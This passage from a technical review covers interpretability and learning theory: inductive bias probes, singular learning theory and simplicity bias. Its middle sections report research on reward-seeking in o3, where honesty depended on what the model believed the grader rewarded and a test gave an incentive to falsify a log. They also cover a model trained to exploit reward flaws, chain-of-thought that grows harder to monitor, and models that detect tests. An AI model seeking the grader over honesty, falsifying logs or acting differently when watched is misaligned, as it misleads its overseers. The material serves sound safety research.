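Diagnostic inputs also don't show where a rule came from. To find out, researchers need copies of the model saved earlier in training or large samples from the base model, as in the rewriting experiment.

### What does it assume when data are scarce?

Researchers often know the correct rule but have no good hypothesis about what a model uses instead. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this situation, called an inductive bias probe. A learner given only a few examples has to fill in the rest by assumption, so its guesses reveal its assumptions.

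The probe starts from a world model, which here means a description of the underlying state that determines the right outputs. In a simple case, a marker moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe then has four steps:

1. The researchers create 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. In each data set they give every state a random label, 0 or 1, so sequences that end in the same place share a label.
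2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each data set.
3. They have every copy label the same new sequences.
4. For each pair of new sequences, they count how often a copy gives both the same label.

If the model tracks position, each copy should give the same label to sequences that end in the same place, whatever that label is. Sequences that end in different places should often get different labels. This gives two scores:

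respecting state = P(same label | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores, one for respecting state and one for distinguishing between states, so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. Both are needed because a model that gave every sequence the same label would respect state perfectly without distinguishing between any states.

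One study's main example is planetary motion. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned copies of the transformer on simple functions of this state, the copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

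The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network couldn't have inferred it from the trajectory. The fine-tuning data therefore included two true force values from each test system, leaving the network to work out only the effect of distance.

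Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data, to see what law the model's predictions followed. The search returned five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true state, and the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

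Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This may read too much into the formulas. The search always returns a formula, and when the predictions are poor, that formula may only fit their errors. The check shows only that the search works on good predictions. The safer conclusion is that the network predicted orbits extremely well without learning a usable notion of force.

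The results for the board game Othello are harder to interpret. A transformer trained on game records chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but on the probe it scored only 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing between states. It was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which is consistent with its being trained to predict the next move. However, a transformer with no training on Othello records scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure the training had made things worse. Yet the same training raised accuracy at identifying which player had more pieces from 75.4% to 95.6%. The network had evidently learned a lot about the board that the probe missed, because the probe measures only what a model relies on when it has very few examples.

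### Which explanation fits best?

Researchers can test competing explanations of a model's behaviour by comparing how well each one predicts it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A model might convert both lengths to the same unit and compare them, or it might separately weigh which number is larger and which unit is larger. In this example, the number favours 110 cm but the unit favours 1.2 m.

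The correct answer depends on the sign of a margin:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units, and the logarithms are base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger. In one test, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75–79% when they were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other.

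Sasaki and colleagues then fitted surrogate models, simple formulas that predict how strongly the language model prefers one answer to the other. Each surrogate used different information about the question. The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each surrogate explained (R²) on metric lengths.

| Information the surrogate uses | All pairs | Nearly equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
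| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| The exact differences in number and in unit | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| The two lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

For nearly equal lengths, the two coarse cues explain most of the model's preferences, and the other surrogates explain almost nothing. A straight-line formula based on the margin may explain little here because these pairs all have margins close to zero, so Sasaki and colleagues repeated the comparison with small neural networks as surrogates, which can represent a sharp change at zero. The cues based on number and unit still did much better.

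A good surrogate might track something that only correlates with the model's real method, so the researchers also intervened on the model's internal activity. They searched for one set of directions that carries the difference in number and another that carries the difference in unit, then replaced the activity along each set with activity from a different question. Suppose the number activity comes from a question whose first number is 100 times the second, a difference of +2, and the unit activity comes from a question comparing millimetres with metres, a difference of −3. The sum is −1, so the model should choose the second quantity.

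The model's answer matched such predictions 89.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The match rate was 80.8% when the researchers looked for the two lengths on a common scale, and 77.7% when they looked for the two numbers and two units separately. With random directions, the rate was close to 50%.

These interventions support the separation into number and unit, but they don't show that the model uses the cues coarsely. The predicted answer came from adding the exact differences, which is the correct way to compare two lengths. The evidence for coarseness comes only from the surrogates. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out exact computation, or a mixture of it and heuristics. As with the arithmetic circuits, the difference between a heuristic and an algorithm is partly one of degree, since a wrong answer from two coarse cues becomes right when the cues are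 exact.

The study covers only short answers. When a related reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it wrote out the conversion to 45.97 mm and answered correctly.

### Why does it act so?

A model that writes good code may be trying to help the user or to satisfy whatever is scoring it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, presents a way to tell these apart. The paper defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether the model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

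To measure this, the researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader. Making a claim about the grader in the prompt is unreliable because models can be suspicious of such claims. The researchers therefore fine-tune the model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and academic papers, that treat the claim as true.

A single claim isn't enough. Suppose the documents report that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the Python programming language, and the model starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also assume that users want them, or the documents may simply have put them in its mind. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority, which could be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. One copy of the model reads that the grader wants list comprehensions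 and the other authority wants ordinary loops. A second copy reads the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (rate when the other authority wants them)

If the copies use comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, the gap is 40 points. If both use them 90% of the time, the gap is zero, because the model tends to use comprehensions either way. A negative gap means the model follows the other authority.

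Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader. The gaps between the other authorities stayed small and changed less.

In one test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The early version of o3 behaved similarly in both cases. The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded, as it also did in a test that gave models an incentive to falsify a log. A model that scores well on honesty may therefore score worse if it comes to believe that graders reward something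 else.

To check the method, the researchers tested it on models whose dispositions they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its rewards, which raised its grader gap on list comprehensions from 33 points to 86. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned this behaviour less strongly. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model showed a large gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please.

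These checks are good evidence that the gap measures whom a model tries to please. The gap's rise during o3's training is harder to interpret. If later versions absorb the documents more thoroughly, even a constant preference for graders would produce a growing gap, while the gap between authorities that the model treats alike would stay near zero. Measuring how firmly each version believes the documents would help test this explanation.

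### Reading the chain of thought

Reading a model's reasons in its chain of thought would be a much easier way to detect these strategies, and it sometimes works. Højmark and colleagues asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, alongside stray data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

The absence of such reasoning is much weaker evidence. A model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and Højmark and colleagues note that its written reasoning often doesn't match its final action. Explanations after the fact can also be wrong, as when Claude said it added numbers by carrying the one. Written reasons are therefore useful leads, but counting them isn't a reliable way to measure how often a model acts on them.

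Reading a model's chain of thought may also become less informative as models improve. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Reading internal activity

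Researchers can instead look inside the model, often with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not be using it. In the bracket networks, some attention patterns predicted the nesting rule even though they interfered with it.

Singh tried to distinguish presence from use by training one probe for the correct label and another for the shortcut, then measuring the angle between them:

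entanglement = |cos(w_label, w_shortcut)|

Here w_label and w_shortcut are the directions the two probes use. Entanglement near 1 means the model represents the label and the shortcut along nearly the same direction, and entanglement near 0 means the two directions are nearly perpendicular. With capitals as the shortcut, entanglement ended at 0.28 in the Llama model and 0.23 in the Gemma model. Penalising entanglement during fine-tuning raised accuracy on ordinary sentences by 10 points in both models. When positive sentences instead began with "Speaker 1" and negative ones with "Speaker 2", the probes could easily detect the prefix, but entanglement stayed below 0.01 and the penalty didn't help.

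The Llama results fit poorly with Singh's conclusion that a shortcut does harm mainly when it is entangled with the label. When the speaker prefix appeared in 99% of the training examples, Llama did about 30 points worse if the prefix was missing, twice the loss from the word-overlap shortcut, which had higher entanglement. Low entanglement therefore doesn't show that a shortcut is harmless. The experiments used only two small models and one random seed.

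Newer tools translate internal activity into words. One, the J-lens, estimates how small changes in a layer's activity affect later processing, and uses the average of these effects to read out the concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that works mostly by discarding noisy estimates. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate facts a model used in its reasoning, though they call this result preliminary.

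Such tools have changed what interpretability researchers aim for. Anthropic's team used to focus on trying to explain networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that this had proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

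A monitor may reveal that a model is thinking about its grader, which is enough to prompt an investigation. But it can't replace analysis like that of Nanda and colleagues, who identified the steps a network used to do modular addition.

### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural tests rely on the assumption that a model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. That assumption is less safe when models can tell they are being tested, and Højmark and colleagues note that models' awareness of their situation is rising. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3's remarks about being tested became more common during reinforcement learning.

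A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Researchers can check whether suspicion changes behavior by comparing cases in which the model voices suspicion with cases in which it doesn't, but a model may also suspect a test without writing so. This problem matters most for diagnostic inputs about goals and honesty, because a model trying to score well may have a strong reason to behave better in a test. It matters less for a task such as counting brackets, which a model has no reason to do differently when tested.

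Comparing two copies avoids part of this problem. Both copies face the same tasks and have the same grounds for suspicion, so suspicion alone shouldn't make them behave differently. How they respond to it can still depend on what they believe the grader wants, and the method is meant to measure that effect.

### What behaviour in training cannot settle

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that some training can't guarantee the intended goal, however well the model behaves during training. The argument has four premises:

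1. **Observable feedback.** Developers can reward only what they can observe. They can't directly reward an agent's beliefs, or answers about facts that are hidden from them.
2. **Ambiguity.** On every training distribution, the intended objective and some other objective make exactly the same behaviour optimal.
3. **Divergence.** On some new distribution, any behaviour that is best for the other objective does very badly on the intended one.
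4. **Indifference.** Training may produce any agent that behaves optimally on the training distributions.

An agent that always pursues an objective other than the intended one can still behave perfectly in training if both objectives call for the same behavior there. Training that doesn't distinguish between perfect agents may therefore produce it, and it will do very badly when the two objectives later diverge. In CoinRun, the intended objective is to collect the coin, and the other is to reach the right-hand end of the level.

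Friedl and colleagues apply this to honesty, calling an answer honest if the agent itself considers it the most probable. Suppose an agent learns to label computer code as correct or faulty, and a human engineer checks its labels. The engineer is always right about the training examples but would miss subtler faults. An honest agent and an agent that predicts what the engineer will think give the same labels throughout training. They differ only on code that fools the engineer, where an honest answer would be most useful.

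If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, the best-scoring agent has to reproduce them, so every fully capable agent is dishonest. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because an agent can't learn to predict them.

The main theorem shows that training *may* produce the wrong agent, but not how likely this is. Its logic resembles that of the spam filter with four rules, but it adds a precise list of assumptions, each of which suggests a way to avoid this outcome.

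Developers can remove the ambiguity by adding situations where the objectives lead to different behavior, such as levels with the coin somewhere else. To train honesty, they could plant subtle faults in code and reward the agent for finding them, including those the engineer would miss. This works only for faults that somebody understands well enough to plant.

Tests after training can also help, because the theorem concerns what training produces and doesn't rule out detecting it later. Diagnostic inputs test the agent on new distributions, and the inductive bias probe tests how it learns new tasks. Højmark and colleagues' method changes what the agent believes about the grader, which can distinguish an honest agent from one that says what it expects the grader to reward. None of these tests guarantees that the agent will behave as intended in untested situations.

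Interpretability could overcome the limit on feedback if developers could read an agent's beliefs and reward it for reporting them. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work. It would require tools that identify what a model believes, but finding the right answer in a network's activity with a probe doesn't show that the network believes it. Training against such a tool could also teach a model to score well on it instead of being honest.

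The proof's least realistic premise is that training is indifferent among the rules that fit the data. Real networks do much better on new inputs than a learner that picks at random among those rules, so training must favour some over others. Whether it favours honesty over predicting the engineer depends on the network's inductive bias, which the proof leaves open.

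## Why one fitting rule is learned rather than another

Trained networks do much better on new inputs than a rule picked at random from those that fit their training data. The usual explanation is that training tends to find simple rules among those that fit, which is called simplicity bias. This bias could also explain why networks learn shortcuts, since a cue such as word overlap is often simpler than the intended rule. How much it explains depends on what "simple" means, and researchers don't agree on that.

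### Four meanings of "simple"

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists seven definitions of simplicity, including the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary and the number of parameters a network needs to learn the rule. Four ideas come up most often: a simple rule has a short description, needs only small weights, is learned early, or results from a large volume of possible weight settings.

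These ideas can conflict even for the spam filter, where four rules fit the training data: copy the first feature, copy the second, AND, and OR. The copying rules are simplest by description length because each mentions only one feature.

A preference for small weights leads to a different answer. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites a proof that for linear models, gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the perfectly fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the filter's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at zero. Emails with both features have the label 1, so w₁ + w₂ must equal 1, and the sum of squares is smallest when both weights are ½. An email with only one feature then scores 0.5, halfway between the 0 that AND would give it and the 1 that OR would.

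To compare volumes, suppose instead that the filter outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold b, and that w₁, w₂ and b are drawn at random between −1 and 1. Among the draws that fit the training data, each copying rule comes up two sevenths of the time, as does OR, but AND comes up only one seventh. AND is rarer because each weight has to be below the threshold while their sum is above it.

The units used to code features can affect which one a model learns early. If the developer codes a link as 2 instead of 1, with the same emails and labels, gradient descent on the linear filter changes w₁ twice as fast as w₂. It stops when 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, at weights of 0.4 and 0.2. A link alone then scores 0.8 and an unknown sender alone scores 0.2, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the filter's decision depends only on whether there is a link.

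This last case also shows how a feature learned early can limit the weight given to a later one. The filter would have given the sender feature a weight of 1 if it had been trained on that feature alone. Here the weight stops at 0.2 because the link feature has already removed most of the error that would have raised it further.

Paren expects the various definitions to agree closely in practice, except on specially constructed functions. That may be true, but small disagreements matter most when two rules fit equally well.

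### A bias without a theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to using simplicity to explain why networks succeed. Classical learning theory links good performance on new data to the simplicity of the whole set of rules a learner can choose from. If that set is limited enough, a rule that does well in training will probably do well on new data from the same source, however complicated the individual rules are. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, yet as a family they can fit arbitrarily large sets of labels.

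Neural networks can learn a wide range of rules. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers could fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. Newer explanations therefore appeal to the simplicity of the rule a network learns. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to good generalisation, and they doubt that a robust one exists, because the length of a rule depends on the language used to describe it. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the world look like a familiar principle of method.

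The objection is strong against the claim that networks succeed *because* they prefer simple rules, but weaker against the claim that they have this preference at all. The preference could still predict what a network will learn when the simple rule is wrong, as it often is with shortcuts.

### How much data a complex rule needs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned the idea of short descriptions into a numerical prediction. They treat learning as compressing the labels of N training examples. The total cost of a rule is

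cost = (bits to describe the rule) + N × (average bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained)

Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label unexplained, while a rule based on shape takes 2,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per label, so it needs fewer bits in total once there are more than 5,000 labelled examples.

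They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into those less than 5 and those greater than 5. The colour of the digit was a simple but unreliable cue. In other experiments, a watermark at the edge of the picture was a complex cue that predicted the labels well but depended on where the picture came from. As the theory predicts, networks switched from colour to shape as the data grew. With still more data, they switched from shape to the watermark, so the extra data made them less robust. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

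The description lengths came from experiments too. Marty and colleagues trained networks on data where only one feature was informative, then added up the networks' extra loss before they had learned it. A "short description" here means that this kind of network can learn the rule from few examples. The theory uses measurements of each feature on its own to predict which one a network will use when both are available, but it doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape.

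### Counting the weights that nearly fit

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory defines simplicity by volume. It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior probability for every possible setting of a network's weights and updates these probabilities on the data, rather than settling on one network. The resulting probabilities, called the posterior, are higher for settings that fit the data better.

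Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, introduces the central quantity with two small examples. The first has a single weight w, and its excess loss, meaning its loss above the minimum, is w². The excess loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. The second has two weights, a and b, and an excess loss of a²b². This is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect solutions form two crossing lines. The area where the excess loss is at most ε shrinks roughly like √ε, as if there were only one weight. If the excess loss were a² + b², it would be zero only at a single point, and the area would be πε, which shrinks much faster.

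In general, the volume of nearly optimal weights around a solution behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

as ε becomes small, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It is ½ in the first two examples and 1 in the third. Each time the tolerance ε is halved, it takes about λ more bits to specify a good enough setting of the weights. If every weight matters independently, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it can be much lower, because many changes to the weights make no difference. For example, if nothing downstream uses a neuron's output, its input weights can take any values.

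The posterior probability of a solution depends on how well it fits and on how much volume surrounds it. Let L be its average loss per example, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct output. After n examples, fitting the data multiplies a setting's probability by e^(−n × loss). Settings with an excess loss well above 1/n therefore count for almost nothing, while those below 1/n keep most of their weight. The volume of settings within 1/n is about (1/n)^λ, so the whole neighbourhood gets a weight of roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this weight is called the free energy:

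F ≈ nL + λ log n

A lower free energy means a higher posterior probability. For two solutions A and B, the log odds are

log [P(A) / P(B)] ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

These are natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

### Two cases

Suppose a simple rule has λ = 20, a complex one has λ = 25, and both fit equally well. With n = 1,000,000, log n is about 13.8, so the simple rule is favored by 5 × 13.8 ≈ 69 nats, or odds of about 10³⁰ to 1.

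Now suppose that the complex rule's loss is lower by 0.0001 per example. The table compares what each rule gains.

| Training examples | Complex rule's gain from better fit (nats) | Simple rule's gain from lower λ (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 46 | Simple wins by 45 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 58 | Simple wins by 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 69 | Complex wins by 31 |

At about 670,000 examples, the more complex rule's better fit offsets its complexity penalty. As in Marty and colleagues' theory, the gain from better fit grows in proportion to the number of examples. The complexity penalty also grows here, but only with the logarithm of that number.

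If a shortcut fits the training data exactly as well as the intended rule, as when the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, more of the same data only strengthens the preference for whichever rule is simpler. But if even a few examples contradict the shortcut, enough data will overcome that preference.

Watanabe's theory also includes the kind of theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues find missing. Under certain conditions, the Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n, so a smaller λ means better predictions. Describing the same weights differently does not change λ, as Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. But the theorem covers predictions averaged over the whole posterior, not those of a single trained network, and it assumes that some setting of the weights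 matches the truth exactly. It also applies only to new data from the training distribution, where a shortcut with a small λ would predict very well.

### Making one bracket rule more complex

If λ helps determine which rule a network learns, changing the data to raise one rule's λ should make networks learn the other rule more often. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this in *Patterning* on the bracket task, in which networks can fit the training data either by counting brackets or by checking that they nest properly.

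They first took 30 trained networks, ranging from ones that counted to ones that checked nesting. For each training string, they estimated how λ would change at a given solution if that string became slightly more common. To do this, they made many small changes to a network's weights and recorded how the loss on that string varied along with the overall loss. Call the resulting value χ_count at a counting solution and χ_nest at a nesting solution. To favour nesting, a developer wants λ to rise for counting and fall for nesting. Under simplifying assumptions, the most efficient small adjustment changes each string's weight in proportion to

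χ_count − χ_nest

A string with values of 3 and 1 should therefore become more common, and a string with values of 1 and 3 less common.

Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, meant to make nesting more complex, are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" strings, meant to make counting more complex, also have two brackets too many of one kind, but their closing brackets tend to come before the opening brackets needed to match them, as in "))(())". Both rules reject every string of either type, so adding these strings gives no direct evidence for one rule over the other.

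Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each type and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data, using ten random seeds and ten orderings. They then tested the networks on the diagnostic strings, where a network scores 1 if it checks nesting and 0 if it counts.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the diagnostic strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
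| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

After the first change, all 100 networks learned to count, as intended. Measurements on existing networks confirmed that the added strings raised λ for nesting solutions and hardly affected it for counting ones. The second change also moved the networks in the predicted direction. The added strings were expected to do this by raising λ for counting, but they lowered λ for both rules, and by much more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation, which assumes tiny changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

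The first result is impressive because the added strings don't appear to favor either rule. However, the experiment included only two modified data sets, so it doesn't show how often an arbitrary change to the data mix would also have shifted the outcome. In the grammar experiments, changing which sentences a model copied had similarly large effects, and researchers found those effects without measuring λ.

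Wang and Murfet also changed the development of a known circuit, the induction circuit, in a language model with 3 million parameters. This circuit continues repeated sequences. For example, after "the cat … the", it predicts "cat". They used the same kind of measurement to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit. Giving those tokens no weight in training almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Giving them four times their usual weight made it form earlier, and the models often developed three attention heads that do the copying instead of the usual one or two.

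### Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner

Gradient descent follows a single path through the possible weights and doesn't compare the volumes around all the solutions. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between gradient descent and these volumes is a hypothesis with some evidence, not a theorem.

One way to test the link is to compare trained networks with networks that fit the same data by chance. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) did this for small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Each network has about 76,000 weights, so guessing settings until one fits is impractical. The researchers instead estimated how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that increasingly avoids accuracy levels it has already visited often.

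When trained on 30 images of handwritten digits, networks using gradient descent got 58.7% of test images right, while a network chosen at random from those that fit the training images perfectly typically got 28.5%. With 600 images, the figures were 88.5% and 75.0%, so the gap fell from 30.2 points to 13.5. The gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for all three network designs on both data sets tested, although for one design it widened between 300 and 600. Volume therefore accounts for more of the result as the data grow, but at these sizes gradient descent still does considerably better than a random choice among fitting networks.

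The bracket networks suggest another mismatch. With the original data, some of the 100 networks learned to count and others learned to check nesting. If each network were a draw from the posterior, a 70:30 split would mean log odds of only about 0.85 nats. With 100,000 training examples and equal losses, the two rules' λ would have to differ by less than 0.1. Such a near tie is possible, but it seems more likely that the path each network took through training affected which rule it learned.

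Order strongly affects what gradient descent learns, whereas a Bayesian learner reaches the same posterior from the same examples in any sequence. In the coloured-shape mazes, agents kept preferring goals from early in training. In the rescaled spam filter, the feature learned faster left little error for the slower one to correct.

Levine describes a case in which the order of learning follows from an exact formula. In a network with several layers but no nonlinear steps, and with suitable starting weights, each independent pattern in the data is learned separately. If a pattern has strength s, the amount a that the network has learned changes at the rate

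da/dt = 2a(s − a) / τ

where τ sets the time scale. Starting from a = 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned after about 3.5τ, and one of strength 0.5 after about 6.2τ. If training stops in between, the network has essentially only the stronger pattern. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes a related tendency in ordinary networks, called spectral bias, to learn smooth, slowly varying parts of a function first. It treats this as distinct from simplicity bias because it concerns the course of training.

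When learning is slow, more data can even make performance worse. Paren trained networks on parity problems, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. More bits make the rule harder to find. One transformer had twice the width, 30 times as many examples and twice as many training steps as another, yet did worse. In the experiments with a fixed number of steps, even training accuracy was low on large data sets, so training had ended before the networks found the rule. The free energy formula can't account for this, because it has no term for how long a solution takes to find.

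### Grokking as a change of solution

Singular learning theory has also been used to explain grokking, the late jump in test accuracy. Cullen and colleagues describe it as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. They stress that the n in the free energy is the number of training examples, not training steps. The data stay the same while a network groks, so the formula can predict which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer but not when gradient descent will reach it.

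For small networks that square their neurons' inputs, they derived λ exactly. With d inputs, p outputs and K neurons, and provided the network isn't too wide,

λ = K(d + p − 1) / 2

Each neuron has d input weights and p output weights. Doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four leaves the result unchanged, so one combination of the weights makes no difference. For addition modulo 7, with 14 inputs and 7 outputs, this gives λ = 10K for K neurons. A typical solution that uses ten neurons has λ = 100, and under further conditions one that effectively uses four has λ = 40. In experiments, estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalisation.

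Attempts to predict the timing have been less successful. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. The change in free energy was only weakly related to how long grokking took. In a second test, on tiny networks that go through several sudden changes, even the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the changes. This is not very surprising, because the difference in free energy between two solutions doesn't measure the obstacles between them.

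The estimates of λ are also imperfect. For low-rank linear networks, where λ is known from theory, Lakkapragada's fitted curve had the right shape but coefficients about 13–14% too small. The estimates for polynomials were also too low. Lakkapragada suggests this is because different polynomials can coincide on the limited range of inputs used. But two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, so a problem with the estimates seems more likely.

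### Depth and architecture

Which rule counts as simple also depends on the network, as the effect of depth on the bracket networks suggests.

Levine's two loss functions show how adding a layer can make one rule simpler than another. In a network that only multiplies its input by a single weight, "multiply by 0" and "multiply by ½" are equally simple, since the loss has the same shape around either value. With two layers, the multiplier is the product ab of two weights. The weights that give a product of 0 form two crossing lines, while those that give ½ form smooth curves. Both rules have λ = ½, but the crossing adds the logarithmic factor mentioned earlier, which increases the volume around the zero rule. This lowers its free energy by log log n, or about 2.6 nats with a million examples, so ignoring the input becomes the simpler rule.

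Differences between real architectures are harder to interpret. In Paren's experiments, noisy labels affected transformers less than plain multilayer networks, but transformers had more trouble learning complex rules, even with plenty of data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the architecture may not be the only cause. The preference for simple rules also depends on the network. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* cites findings that transformers have a stronger simplicity bias than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, and that changing the function each neuron applies to its input can alter the bias.

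### What the theories predict in advance

Marty and colleagues predicted the amount of data at which networks would switch features, and Wang and Murfet predicted which way their changes to the data would push the networks. Both groups already knew the competing rules and had trained networks that used each one, whereas a developer can't measure λ for a shortcut they haven't thought of.

Describing grokking as a move to a solution with lower λ mostly restates what happened, unless someone measures λ for both solutions before the move and uses the measurements to predict the outcome. Likewise, attributing GPT-4.1's nineteenth-century persona to its prior mostly restates the result until someone measures that prior independently.

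Even for modular addition, researchers don't know whether the theory predicts the method networks learn. Levine lists as an open problem whether the solutions with the smallest λ must use the Fourier method. The first case worth checking has a modulus of 5 and nine neurons. If the answer is no, a solution can be simple in the theory's sense without being easy for people to interpret.

Levine also proposes a one-dimensional version of the coin game in which a small network learns by imitating perfect play. The problem is to calculate the probability that the network will learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin", given how often the coin appears away from the right-hand end in training. For linear policies, a theorem shows that the way the input is encoded determines which rule is learned, much as in the rescaled spam filter. For networks with as few as two hidden neurons, the problem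 was still open in September 2026, even when the coin is always at the right-hand end.

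## What theory says about learning to reason from rewards

The theories in the last section assume a fixed set of labelled examples. In RLVR, the model writes the attempts it learns from, so every change to its weights also changes its training data. The checker scores only the final answer, so the score doesn't show which steps deserve credit.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that learning from a single reward for each whole attempt doesn't inherently require more data than learning from rewards for each step, provided the attempts cover the relevant behaviour well enough. This result concerns how much can be learned from the data in principle, and doesn't settle whether a network that generates its own attempts will learn to reason from them.

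### Following a chain

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that rewarding only the final answer can teach a small transformer to reason through a simple task. The model reads a shuffled list of links that form two chains of n points each, followed by a starting point. It must name the last point on the starting point's chain. For example, if the chains are 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4 and the starting point is 7, the answer is 5. The model writes one point after another until it writes the end of either chain, and it gets a reward of 1 if that is the right end and 0 otherwise.

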